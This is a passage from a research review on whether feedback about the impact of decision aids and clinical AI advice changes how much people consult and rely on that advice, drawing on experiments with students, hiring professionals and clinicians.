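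This measure is indirect because the software recorded whether students asked for advice, but not why. Besides feedback, the two experiments also differed in their students and payment rules. Some of the requests don't look like tests of the algorithm. On easier displays, students were right 95% of the time when they decided alone but 83% when they had asked for advice. Students who were testing the algorithm against an answer they were sure of should not have been misled by its mistakes, so some must have been unsure, or have given way when its advice differed from their own answer.

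On the harder displays, students who asked for the algorithm's advice usually followed it, agreeing with it at least 83% of the time on average in every group. The advice was a single arrow with no explanation, so they could do little else with it. Doctors and managers usually have more to examine, so requests in this task are a narrow measure of engagement.

### Clicking to see an equation

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe an emergency room where doctors had to use an accurate formula for detecting heart disease during part of a research programme. When the formula became optional, they used it for 2.8% of patients. Sieck and Arkes suspected that people neglect such tools because they overrate their own judgment, and ran three experiments to test whether correcting this overconfidence would lead people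 to consult the tools.

Participants played a lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. They saw each juror's age, political party, drinking habits, religious attendance and opinion of sex before marriage. The jurors were real people who had answered an American survey in 1993, so the researchers knew the correct answers. An equation combining these five facts was right for 77% of the people whose answers were used to build it, and for 74% of a separate group. Participants read the 77% figure, with a warning that the equation might do slightly worse on new people.

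Participants had to click a button to see the equation's prediction for a juror. The clicks measured engagement, and the share of choices that matched the equation measured reliance. Participants who received feedback got it during or just after a first block of jurors, and all participants then judged 60 more without feedback. The results below are for those last 60, with the second experiment's groups combined in proportion to their size.

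| Feedback in the first block | Viewed the equation: without feedback → with it | Matched the equation: without feedback → with it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer after each juror | 43% → 30% (not significant) | No significant difference |
| A graph of confidence and accuracy | 33% → 38% (not significant) | 82% → 84% (not significant) |
| Questions about disagreements with the equation | 28% → 44% | 81% → 85% (not significant) |
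| A graph of confidence and accuracy, with a test on its contents | 48% → 68% | 78% → 87% |

The first experiment tested outcome feedback on 114 students. Students who learned the correct answer after each of 120 jurors didn't look at the equation more often later, and may have looked less. They were no more accurate and no less overconfident. Students with access to the equation were right 65% of the time, slightly better than students without it but well below the equation's 74%.

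Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received no feedback guessed 61% on average, and those who had received it guessed 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups. Participants had therefore learned something from outcome feedback about their disagreements with the equation, but they had not consulted the equation more as a result. They may not have drawn the lesson until they were asked.

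In the second experiment, 148 students and university employees each received $10. Everyone could view the equation and got outcome feedback in the first block. Some then saw a graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, first for all jurors, then for those on whom they had agreed with the equation, and finally for those on whom they had disagreed.

The last of these graphs was close to impact feedback. Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant disagreed with the equation, exactly one of them was right. A participant who was right in 25% of disagreements could infer that the equation was right in the other 75%, and that always adopting its answer would have gained her a net 50 correct answers per 100 disagreements. Yet the graph had no clear effect on how often people viewed the equation or matched it. One possible reason is that the result was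 presented as a lesson about confidence, so participants had to work out for themselves what it meant for their use of the equation.

After every 40 jurors, other participants in the same experiment had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when their predictions differed from the equation's. They received no figure, but they later viewed the equation for 44% of jurors, compared with 28% for people who had not answered the question. The share of their choices that matched the equation rose by only about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Here the question seems to have increased engagement more than reliance.

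It is less clear why the prompt worked. Participants couldn't answer the question properly without looking at the equation during the first block, so they had more practice clicking the button. Sieck and Arkes suggest this may have made the equation more familiar and acceptable. They found no sign that the question reduced overconfidence.

Their third experiment, with 75 students, made the feedback harder to ignore. Participants first judged 60 jurors without the equation or any outcome feedback. Half then studied a graph of their confidence and accuracy and had to enter both figures from memory, along with the direction and size of the correction their confidence needed. They could look at the graph again, but they couldn't continue until every answer was right. The equation became available only after that.

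Students who had done this exercise viewed the equation for about 12 more of the final 60 jurors than the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation (p = 0.023). They were also more accurate (68% versus 64%).

This is the best evidence from these experiments that feedback can increase engagement. The exercise gave students no information about the equation, so learning how good it was can't be the reason they looked more. The result fits the idea that people ask for advice when they discover they have overrated themselves.

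There is less evidence that lower confidence caused the change. Both groups reported an average confidence of 74% in the final block, and overconfidence fell only because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had expected this might happen, because people who looked at the equation also saw the equation's confidence level, which could have raised their own confidence again. In a separate check without the equation, the exercise reduced confidence from about 75% to 71%, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. Students who had just typed in how wrong they were may also have taken the new button as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

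Some participants looked at the equation without relying on it. One wrote that they often used it to verify their intuition, but kept to their gut when the two differed. A count of clicks would make this person look highly engaged, though the equation was unlikely to change their mind. Another followed the equation only when they had no idea of their own.

### Feedback that raised the use of bad advice

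People who learn that an adviser has done well may also follow its bad advice. Daschner and Obermaier, in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, tested this in two online experiments on business forecasting. They found that feedback on the quality of past advice increased the use of later advice, even when it was worse than the person's own first forecast.

Daschner's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction*, details what appears to be an earlier version of these experiments. In the first, 205 people at a German university, with an average age of about 23, played managers of a company launching a product. For each of nine countries, they saw a chart of the last 14 weeks of sales and forecast the next week's demand. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human colleague,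 and gave a final forecast. All participants earned €2, and the five most accurate earned another €25 each.

The advice was usually more accurate than the participants' own forecasts, but the researchers arranged for it to be less accurate in two countries. The advice was off by about 14% in the second country, while the typical participant's first forecast was off by about 6%. In the seventh, the advice was off by 50% and the typical first forecast by 7%.

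After each forecast, one group saw the percentage errors of their first forecast, their final forecast and the advice. The other group received no feedback. Participants who saw the errors could calculate the advice's impact on each forecast by subtracting their final error from their first. For example, if a participant's first forecast was off by 10% and her final one by 7%, the advice had reduced her error by 3 percentage points. The feedback did not include a running total of this impact.

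The experiment measured weight of advice, so it concerns reliance. Participants who received feedback gave the two pieces of bad advice 0.155 more weight on average than those who didn't (p < 0.001). If the true demand is 100, a participant's first forecast is 107 and the advice is 150, an extra weight of 0.155 moves her final forecast 0.155 × (150 − 107), or about 6.7 units, further from the truth. Feedback accounted for about 10% of the variation that other factors in the analysis didn't explain, which is a moderate effect in statistical terms.

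Participants may not have been wrong to behave this way. By the seventh country, most of those with feedback had just seen the advice beat their first forecast four times in a row, which was a good reason to give it more weight. Although they couldn't know the true demand in advance, they could compare the advice with the chart, and a forecast that was off by 50% should have looked odd beside 14 weeks of sales. The finding matters to anyone whose job includes catching a system's errors.

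Daschner calls the extra use of bad advice "overtrust" and describes it as replacing a careful search for information with a habit of accepting advice. The experiment didn't measure how carefully participants searched.

How the weights changed from one forecast to the next gives a more complicated picture than a simple rise in trust:

| Change in weight of advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
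|---|---|---|
| After good advice | +0.003 | −0.080 |
| After bad advice | −0.087 | +0.168 |

After good advice, the group without feedback gave less weight to the next piece of advice. Feedback prevented this fall but didn't raise the weight. Two of the six changes in this average were from good advice to bad, so part of the fall may be sensible caution. The same group's large rise in weight after bad advice also suggests that they were judging each piece on its merits. They never learned that the advice had been bad, so they probably gave it little weight because it looked implausible, then returned to their usual weight when the next piece looked reasonable. If so, feedback on past quality may have distracted people from judging the current advice.

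People who received feedback gave advice less weight after seeing it fail, but the difference between the groups disappeared after the next round of feedback. Daschner suggests, but did not test, a summary that shows how often and by how much advice has improved a person's forecasts, so that the latest result counts for less. This would be impact feedback in the full sense.

Daschner and Obermaier's second experiment tested a different remedy by showing people a range of likely values instead of a single forecast. This seemed to help them weight advice more in line with its quality, but it helped less when the range was less informative. Unlike feedback on earlier cases, a range gives people information for judging the current one.

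### Nine hundred people with hiring experience

Hiring managers often prefer their own impressions of candidates to a formula, even though formulas predict job performance better. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, tested whether feedback would change this. They recruited working people with at least two years of hiring experience through the online services Amazon Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics. The final sample of 900 had a median of five years' experience.

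The task was a modified version of one that Jackson and colleagues had used in 2019. Participants chose between two job candidates 20 times, and also predicted how well each candidate would perform on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw each candidate's percentile on a test of cognitive ability, a test of conscientiousness and an unstructured interview. A formula combined these scores:

predicted performance = 0.5 × cognitive ability + 0.4 × conscientiousness + 0.1 × interview

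The software multiplied each score by its weight, so participants only had to add three numbers to get the formula's prediction. The weighted scores appeared automatically with every decision, so the experiment had no measure of engagement, such as a click to reveal the prediction.

After each decision, participants saw how far their own predictions had been from the candidates' performance, how far the formula's had been, both, or neither. Thiele and colleagues expected the group that saw both to rely on the formula most, because comparing the two after each decision would give them the clearest evidence that the formula was better.

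Neither kind of feedback had a significant overall effect on reliance, and combining them had no additional effect. This was true whether reliance was measured by how often participants chose the same candidate as the formula or by how close their predictions were to the formula's. For choices, the estimates correspond to differences of less than 1 percentage point, and a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the true differences are unlikely to be much more than 3 points in either direction. This is much stronger evidence against a large effect than the Sydney researchers' result, which came from 65 students.

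The one exception was that participants who saw no feedback on their own errors made predictions that drifted slightly away from the formula's over the 20 decisions, while the others' predictions stayed about as close as before. Thiele and colleagues describe the effect as almost zero and doubt that it matters in practice. The pattern resembles Daschner's result, in which feedback mostly prevented a decline.

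### Why the hiring study found no effect

The hiring study and the forecasting experiments gave participants similar feedback but reached different results. The type of decision doesn't seem to explain the difference. Thiele and colleagues' participants also made numerical predictions, so although a hiring choice is all or nothing, they could have moved their predictions part of the way towards the formula's, as a forecaster can with advice.

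Thiele and colleagues made the feedback noisy by generating each candidate's performance from the formula's own prediction plus a random error. In effect, they converted the prediction to log-odds, added a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and converted the result back to a percentage. No other method using the same information could do better on average, but the formula would still have looked unreliable. If it predicted 50 for a candidate, the actual figure would fall outside 27 to 73 about a third of the time.

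One example in the study's materials has a candidate A with a predicted performance of 60.4 and a candidate B with 76.4. In log-odds these are 0.42 and 1.17, a difference of 0.75. The difference between two independent random errors has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the probability that B turns out better is

Φ(0.75 / 1.41) ≈ 0.70

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula's choice would be the worse one about 30% of the time. Over 20 such pairs, it would typically fail 6 times, but it could easily fail anywhere from 2 to 10 times. A participant would also have seen cases where her own guess was closer than the formula's. In the sample feedback screen, a guess of 50 for one candidate was off by 6 points and the formula's prediction by 6.9.

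In their discussion of earlier work, Sieck and Arkes describe how this kind of noise can lead people to abandon the best strategy available. When a good rule fails by chance, people may take the failure as a reason to try another. Noise could also explain why 120 rounds of outcome feedback had no effect in Sieck and Arkes's own first experiment. In the forecasting experiment, by contrast, the advice was usually better than the participant's own forecast, so its advantage was easier to see. This explanation is plausible, but none of these researchers varied the amount of noise. A direct test would show the same errors to some hiring managers one decision at a time and to others as a total after all 20 decisions.

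**Prior distrust.** People who distrust a formula from the start might dismiss any evidence in its favour. Thiele and colleagues measured trust with five questions before the first decision and adjusted for it in their analysis. Trust had almost no correlation with reliance (0.001 for choices and −0.028 for predictions). Distrust doesn't seem to have reduced reliance overall, but they don't report whether feedback worked better on people who started with more trust.

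Members of an online panel who answer surveys for money may not read feedback carefully. Thiele and colleagues excluded anyone who failed one of five attention checks, and participants mostly chose the candidate they had rated higher, so they seem to have understood the task. Daschner's participants also took part online and did respond to feedback, but they could compete for a bonus, whereas Thiele and colleagues mention no reward for accuracy. A reward might not have helped, though. According to Sieck and Arkes, an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) found that motivating participants more made them use a decision rule less.

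An online panel also can't reproduce the stakes of real hiring. A manager who picks the wrong person may have to work with them for years, while a participant moves on to the next pair.

Thiele and colleagues suggest that experienced people may rely more on intuition when a task resembles their job. Other research supports the link between experience and intuition. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that experienced forecasters discounted algorithmic advice more than lay people did. In the experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people who knew more about baseball were less willing to use a simple rule for picking award winners, and made worse predictions as a result. Whitecotton (1996), cited by Sieck and Arkes, found that financial analysts who were more confident in their forecasting relied less on a decision aid.

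These findings concern how much experienced people use advice, not how they respond to feedback about it. If they use little advice at first, they have more room to increase their use. The hiring study can't settle whether experience affects the response to feedback because it had no comparison group without hiring experience. Among its participants, years of experience had almost no correlation with trusting the formula or matching its choices.

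**A weak measure of reliance.** The study's main measure may also have been unable to detect a change in reliance. In the example above, candidate B scored higher than candidate A on all three tests, so anyone who read the scores would probably choose B, with or without the formula. The instructions also told participants which tests were good predictors and which were weak. Thiele and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the groups behaved so similarly, though they doubt that it affected their main conclusion.

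The near-zero correlation between trust and matching choices is another reason to doubt that matching measures reliance. People who say they trust a formula should normally follow it at least a little more often, so matching may mainly reflect how obvious each choice was. The second measure, closeness of predictions, is less open to this objection because people can pick the better candidate without matching the formula's number. It also showed no overall effect of feedback.

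The results would have been easier to interpret if participants had needed to click a button to see the formula's total, as in Sieck and Arkes's experiments. The researchers would then have known whether feedback led anyone to consult the formula, even when the choice of candidate stayed the same.

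## Experiments with clinicians on simulated cases

A direct test would randomly choose some clinicians to see how much advice had changed their own results, show the others nothing, and compare how often each group opened explanations or asked for more information. No published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have instead studied how clinicians respond to advice and explanations, mostly using descriptions of patients on a screen. Most of these studies measured reliance, though a few recorded some form of engagement.

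### Prostate scans before and after feedback

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. In the first round, clinicians diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans, saw an AI system's prediction and then gave a final diagnosis. After a gap meant to let them forget the cases, the same clinicians were shown their own first-round performance, the AI's, and their performance with the AI's help. In the second round, they saw the AI's prediction from the start.

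A clinician can get impact feedback by subtracting the first figure from the third. The first two figures also provide an accuracy comparison, so if her behaviour changes, she could be responding to the impact feedback or to the comparison.

The design can't isolate the effect of the figures, because all the clinicians received them and the order of work changed at the same time. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists agreed with software more often when they saw its findings from the start, even though they received no feedback. The new order alone could therefore explain any increase in how often the clinicians followed the AI in the second round. Comparing diagnoses between the two rounds also measures only reliance on the AI, not how closely the clinicians examined its predictions.

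*Do as AI say*, a web-based experiment with radiology cases, suggests instead preparing clinicians by having them practise on a library of test cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. The paper leaves open what this training should look like. Such practice would show clinicians where the system fails, which a single impact figure leaves out. The moving-dots experiments offer some indirect support, since practice on harder displays increased requests for advice more clearly than score summaries did.

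### Do doctors know what influences them?

Showing doctors the measured impact of advice would be less useful if they already knew how much it affected them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) collected some evidence on whether doctors know this from 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience, in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

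The doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient they chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Experts don't agree on the best doses of either. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four as practice. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw one of three things: the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the doses suggested by a system called the AI Clinician, or those suggestions with an explanation. Each suggestion was based on a group of past patients, and the explanation listed the five features that made the current patient most typical of that group.

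Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the doses.

| Shown besides the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 83 seconds |
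| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The AI's suggestions changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect on prescriptions. Doctors also took about the same time with or without an explanation. Time is the only indication of engagement in these results, and it covers the whole case, so a doctor could have read the explanation and spent less time on the patient's chart.

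The shifts overstate the influence of the advice. Nagendran and colleagues counted a difference of 50 ml in either direction as +50, so chance differences could not cancel out. If two groups of doctors saw identical screens and their average doses differed by 30 ml by chance, this method would record a shift of 30. Showing doctors other doctors' doses produced a shift of 70, which was not statistically significant but was only 20 less than the AI's. If a hospital told its doctors "the AI changed your fluid doses by 90 ml an hour", that figure would include a good deal of noise. It would also measure only a change in decisions, since nobody knows whether the new doses were better.

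After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and senior doctors gave 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained suggestions. The researchers concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

The mismatch is a reason to show doctors the measured effects of advice. If a doctor's impression of what helped her is a poor guide to what affected her decisions, she may keep opening explanations that never change a prescription, or skip ones that would. She can't correct that impression just by thinking about it, but she could with a measurement.

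But people who lack information may still not use it once they have it, as Sieck and Arkes found with outcome feedback. The figure could also reduce engagement. In this experiment, the explanations made no measurable difference, and a busy doctor who was told so might reasonably ignore them.

The evidence for the mismatch is also weaker than it looks. The researchers compared ratings with the distance between a doctor's dose and the suggested dose. Like adherence, that distance doesn't show whether the doctor would have chosen the same dose anyway. An explanation can also be useful because it exposes a bad suggestion, and a doctor who rates it highly for that reason should end up further from the suggested dose. And if the 12 main cases were split evenly among the four conditions, each doctor saw only three explained suggestions, which is very little data for judging an individual.

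### Thirty-two physicians who knew how far they had moved

Doctors in another experiment judged quite accurately how much advice influenced them. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to review the records of 59 critically ill patients. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival in intensive care, saw a computed estimate and then gave a final one. They also decided whether to admit the patient to intensive care or offer palliative care, assuming that the pandemic had made beds scarce.

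At the end, the physicians rated how much the software had influenced their decisions. The correlation between these ratings and their median weight of advice was 0.81, which is very high for a self-report. Unlike participants in the sepsis experiment, they rated influence rather than the usefulness of an explanation. They had also entered an estimate before and after the advice for each of 59 patients, so they had repeatedly seen whether their estimates changed.

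This weakens the case for telling clinicians only how often advice changed their minds, at least when they record a first answer, because they may already have a good idea of how often it did. They are less likely to know whether the changes were improvements. A physician can remember raising her estimate from 40% to 50% without knowing which was closer to the truth, which full impact feedback would include.

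The experiment was designed mainly to test the effect of explanations. The physicians believed they were using two independent AI systems, one of which explained its estimates with a chart of the most important factors. In fact, both gave the same estimates, and the researchers had generated the values in the chart at random. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

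These weights measure reliance, and quite different levels of engagement could produce the same result. A physician who ignored the chart would give the advice the same weight with or without it. So might a physician who studied the chart, noticed that it made little sense and relied on her own judgment of the estimate. Some physicians did question the chart's contents in the final questionnaire. Since the chart held no real information, physicians had no good reason to rely more on the advice after seeing it.

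The medians include the 30% of cases in which physicians didn't move toward the advice at all. In the other cases, the median weight was 0.5, or halfway toward the advice. The median time physicians spent on a patient fell from 198 seconds for the first to 152 seconds for the last, but the weight they gave the advice showed no significant trend.

The explanations did seem to affect trust. At least seven months after the experiment, the physicians who could remember the two systems gave the one with explanations a median trust score of 7 out of 10 and the other a 4. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), which evaluated a prototype that advises on staff rotas, found a similar mismatch between attitudes and behaviour. Participants welcomed the explanations, and four linked them to a greater willingness to act on the advice, but explanations did not change how many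 pieces of advice participants accepted. Researchers who tested impact feedback by asking clinicians whether they liked it could easily get a favourable answer unrelated to behaviour.

Clinicians who learn that advice is helping them less than it could may not learn why. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The second mistake is a kind of double counting. If a radiologist and an AI system both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement is weaker confirmation than independent evidence would be. A radiologist who saw an impact figure close to zero would learn that something was wrong, but not whether to trust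 the AI more or to be less impressed when it agrees with her.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that giving radiologists contextual information that the AI did not have improved their performance. Learning more about the patient helped these radiologists more than seeing a prediction did. This is a reason to count how often clinicians request patient information as well as how often they open the advice.

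### Asking for more about the patient

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, counted such requests. Earlier studies had found that family doctors diagnosed patients more accurately if they saw a list of possible diagnoses at the start of a consultation. The researchers wanted to know whether the list worked by making doctors less certain of their first idea, so that they looked for more information.

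In their second experiment, 248 family doctors in England each read two short cases, such as one about a patient with chest pain, then gave a first diagnosis and rated how certain they were. For the second case only, they then saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses. In both cases they could request up to seven further facts about the patient, one at a time, before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers had chosen facts that did little to confirm or rule out a diagnosis, such as a normal heart trace.

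According to both the paper's text and its averages, doctors requested more facts with suggestions (4.37) than without (4.16). The paper reports an incidence rate ratio of 0.950 for these requests, which could be misread as a 5% fall. Such a ratio divides one average count by another, and 4.16 divided by 4.37 is about 0.95, so the published ratio apparently has the cases without suggestions on top. The ratio for the number of alternative diagnoses fits this reading too, since doctors listed an average of 1.32 without suggestions and 1.25 with them, and the paper gives 1.062.

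Reversing the comparison gives about 5% more requests with suggestions than without, with a 95% interval from 3% fewer to 15% more. The experiment therefore found no clear effect on engagement, although a large one is unlikely. Suggestions always came with the second case, so practice or tiredness could have hidden a small effect or made one appear.

Certainty had a much clearer relationship with requests. Doctors requested about 8% fewer facts for each extra point of certainty on a scale from 0 to 10, so a doctor two points more certain than a colleague would make about 16% fewer requests, or 3.6 instead of 4.3. This fits the idea that feedback could raise engagement by correcting overconfidence. But Kourtidis and colleagues did not manipulate certainty, and a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis may have good reason to be sure and to stop asking. Impact feedback also describes past cases,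 so it might not lower certainty about the current patient.

Most doctors had found their own diagnosis on the list, and the researchers suspected that some had used it to confirm what they already thought. In a third experiment, they removed the most likely diagnosis and gave the shortened list to a new group of doctors. The comparison below includes only doctors whose first diagnosis was the one the researchers expected.

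| | Facts requested | Doctors who changed their diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 4.12 | 18.0% |
| List with the expected diagnosis | 4.38 | 9.4% |
| List without it | 4.42 | 18.9% |

Doctors were half as likely to change their diagnosis when the list contained it, but they requested almost the same number of facts. Judged by request counts alone, the two lists would have seemed to have the same effect. The doctors came from separate experiments, so the comparison isn't randomised, but the difference in changed diagnoses was statistically significant.

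The pattern suggests a risk for feedback reports. If seeing her own diagnosis on a list can reassure a doctor, a report that her diagnoses usually matched the advice might reassure her too. She could keep asking as many questions as before but become less willing to act on the answers, though nobody has tested this.

### Advice that prompts a second look

Advice that conflicts with a doctor's own view might have the opposite effect. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 critical-care physicians in the United States, who each made treatment decisions for four to six difficult sepsis patients. Physicians received one of three kinds of AI advice for all but one randomly chosen patient. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance, so the researchers could calculate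 how often physicians chose one of the best.

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice | Said it made them rethink the case | Said it added burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 5 physicians | 0 |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 2 physicians | 3 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0 | 5 |
| None | 47.1% | – | – | – |

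The recommendations were often poor, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also seemed to do better than physicians without advice, though that difference was not statistically significant. Sivaraman and colleagues think the advice prompted physicians to reconsider the patient.

Seven of the 158 physicians who wrote comments said the AI had made them think harder about a case or re-evaluate it, although nobody had asked about this specifically. One spent more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", which sounds more like accountability than curiosity about the advice. When physicians could tick ways in which the AI had influenced them, those with a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say that it made them second-guess their plan. They were also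 more likely to say that it made them reassess the patient, but chance could explain that difference.

The physicians' measured behaviour is consistent with these comments but does not confirm them. The researchers arranged treatments on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other, and checked whether physicians chose the recommended square, a neighbouring square or a more distant one. When the recommendation was good, the share who chose a neighbouring treatment fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. When the recommendation was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, and neighbouring treatments were much more likely than distant ones to be among the best. For one patient, physicians with the advice more often chose to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed, a conditional plan that the AI could not recommend.

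A physician who averaged her plan and the AI's would also choose a neighbouring square. Averaging doesn't easily explain why physicians moved in opposite directions for good and poor advice, so some of them probably did judge its quality. But the pattern comes from only six patients, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. They report decision times only for the whole study, with a median of 106 seconds per decision, and they did not count requests for information. Their evidence that physicians thought harder is therefore limited to the physicians' treatment choices and self-reports.

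Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) measured attention more directly in a small eye-tracking study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. They put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then change the doses. The researchers deliberately made some recommendations unsafe.

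Physicians looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a statistically significant increase of about 37%. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommended dose. Physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the sample was too small to establish whether this difference was real.

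The number of looks also had no strong relationship with how much the advice changed a physician's dose, so attention did not predict reliance well. Physicians did not look more at the types of explanation they later rated as more useful. With 19 participants, the eye-tracking study could have missed a moderate relationship in either case.

Sivaraman and colleagues also tested their AI on the records of 6,928 past patients, and the results show that a single overall figure can hide differences between patients. They scored treatment decisions by combining survival with changes in the severity of illness. Overall, following the AI scored 2.97 points better than what the original clinicians had done. Among patients with abnormal results in at least five areas, such as heart, liver and kidney function, it scored 2.98 points worse. That second figure alone could be due to chance, but the AI's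 results relative to the clinicians' were significantly worse for these patients than for the rest. A physician who knew only the overall figure might check the advice less for all her patients, including the complicated ones, for whom checking is most useful.

Few physicians asked for such figures unprompted. In their written comments, 23 asked what caused the AI's advice and 4 asked how accurate it was, though they might have valued an accuracy or impact figure if offered one. In Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 experiment, doctors said that evidence from randomised trials would matter somewhat more to their use of an AI system than observational evidence (3.33 against 3.01 out of 5), so how a hospital calculates an impact figure might affect how seriously they take it. This is also a self-report, so it deserves the same caution as their ratings of explanations.

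### Leaving the advice unopened

In most of these experiments, the advice appeared whether or not the clinician wanted it. Sintchenko, Coiera and colleagues made it optional in *Comparative Impact of Guidelines, Clinical Data, and Decision Support on Prescribing Decisions* (2004). They gave 31 specialists in intensive care or infectious disease eight simulated cases on a website and asked which antibiotics, if any, they would prescribe. Depending on the case, the specialists could open treatment guidelines, laboratory reports, laboratory reports with a decision-support system, or none of these.

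Specialists opened the guidelines in 39% of the cases that offered them, the laboratory reports in 58% and the decision-support system in 60%. These rates measure engagement directly. Infectious disease specialists opened these aids significantly less often than intensive-care specialists, perhaps because they already knew more about the subject.

Using the decision-support system with the laboratory report raised agreement with a panel of experts from 65% to 97%. With the guidelines alone, agreement was 67%. But specialists took an average of 245 seconds per decision with the system, compared with 113 seconds without help.

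Sintchenko and colleagues combined use and quality in a "clinical impact score", which was 0.58 for the decision-support system and 0.26 for the guidelines. The scores seem to come from multiplying the share of cases in which specialists opened the help by the share of good decisions when they did (0.60 × 0.97 and 0.39 × 0.67). They are not impact in the sense of impact feedback, because they give the tool credit for the 65% of decisions that specialists would have got right without it. Counting only the improvement gives

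decision support: 0.60 × (97 − 65) ≈ 19 more good decisions per 100 cases

guidelines: 0.39 × (67 − 65) ≈ 1 more good decision per 100 cases

The system looks about twice as valuable as the guidelines when judged by the published scores, and more than twenty times as valuable when judged by improvement. The second ratio is unreliable because the guidelines' gain was tiny. Both calculations assume that specialists who opened the help would otherwise have done as well as those working without it. If the more careful specialists were the ones who opened it, the true gain is smaller.

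Specialists left the system unopened in 40% of cases, although a gain of 32 percentage points for about two extra minutes seems worthwhile for a seriously ill patient. They may have been sure of the answer in those cases, or underestimated the system. They couldn't have known the size of the gain, because the researchers calculated it afterwards. If the researchers had told half of the specialists about it before a second set of cases, the study would have directly tested whether an impact figure changes engagement. The website was already recording which help they opened, but the figure would have described the group's results, not each specialist's own.

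### What simulated cases can and can't show

Simulated cases make that kind of test practical. Researchers can give every doctor the same patients, whereas on a real ward, doctors who open more explanations may simply have more puzzling patients. Researchers can also decide in advance how good the advice will be, log each request, and include dangerous recommendations without putting anyone at risk.

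Personal impact figures are harder to produce because they need a long record for each doctor, and simulations are short. The invented doctor changed 12 diagnoses per 100 patients because of advice, so she would change about two in 16 cases and about seven in 59. Researchers would have to show her a figure that was mostly noise, use a whole group's results, or make a figure up.

The record would build up faster in intensive care, because advice changes more decisions there. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians changed a dose in 105 of 228 simulated trials (46%) after seeing an AI's suggestion. To estimate how such changes affect results, researchers would need a panel of specialists like the one Sivaraman and colleagues used, and would have to accept the panel's opinion as the right answer.

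The way an experiment lets people ask for information can also limit what it finds. In the earlier studies of diagnostic suggestions, family doctors could ask anything, and in those that used written cases they asked an average of 19 questions. Kourtidis and colleagues offered only seven facts and made participants rate each one before requesting another, which left little room for requests to increase and made each one more work. Their participants received a £10 voucher for about 15 minutes' work, while those in the earlier written-case studies were paid for three hours and offered individual feedback they could use as evidence of professional development. Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that doctors in the earlier studies took the task more seriously.

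Doctors in a simulation probably check less often than they would on a ward because no patient is harmed if they skip a check, but they probably also check more often because no other patient is waiting. The rate of checking in an experiment could therefore be too high or too low. Comparing doctors who see an impact figure with doctors who don't is more reliable, since both groups work under the same artificial conditions. But a figure that persuades a doctor to open explanations during a quiet hour at a computer might not persuade her in the middle of a night shift. A single session also can't show whether she would still read the figure after receiving it every month for a year.

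## A retailer's field data: showing pricing managers the revenue effect of their decisions

From 2010 to 2013, the clothing retailer Zara logged the clearance prices its managers set for women's clothes and the prices its software had recommended. During those years it also began showing managers how much revenue their prices had brought in. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed about 374,000 of these pricing decisions, from 56 countries at first and 84 by the end.

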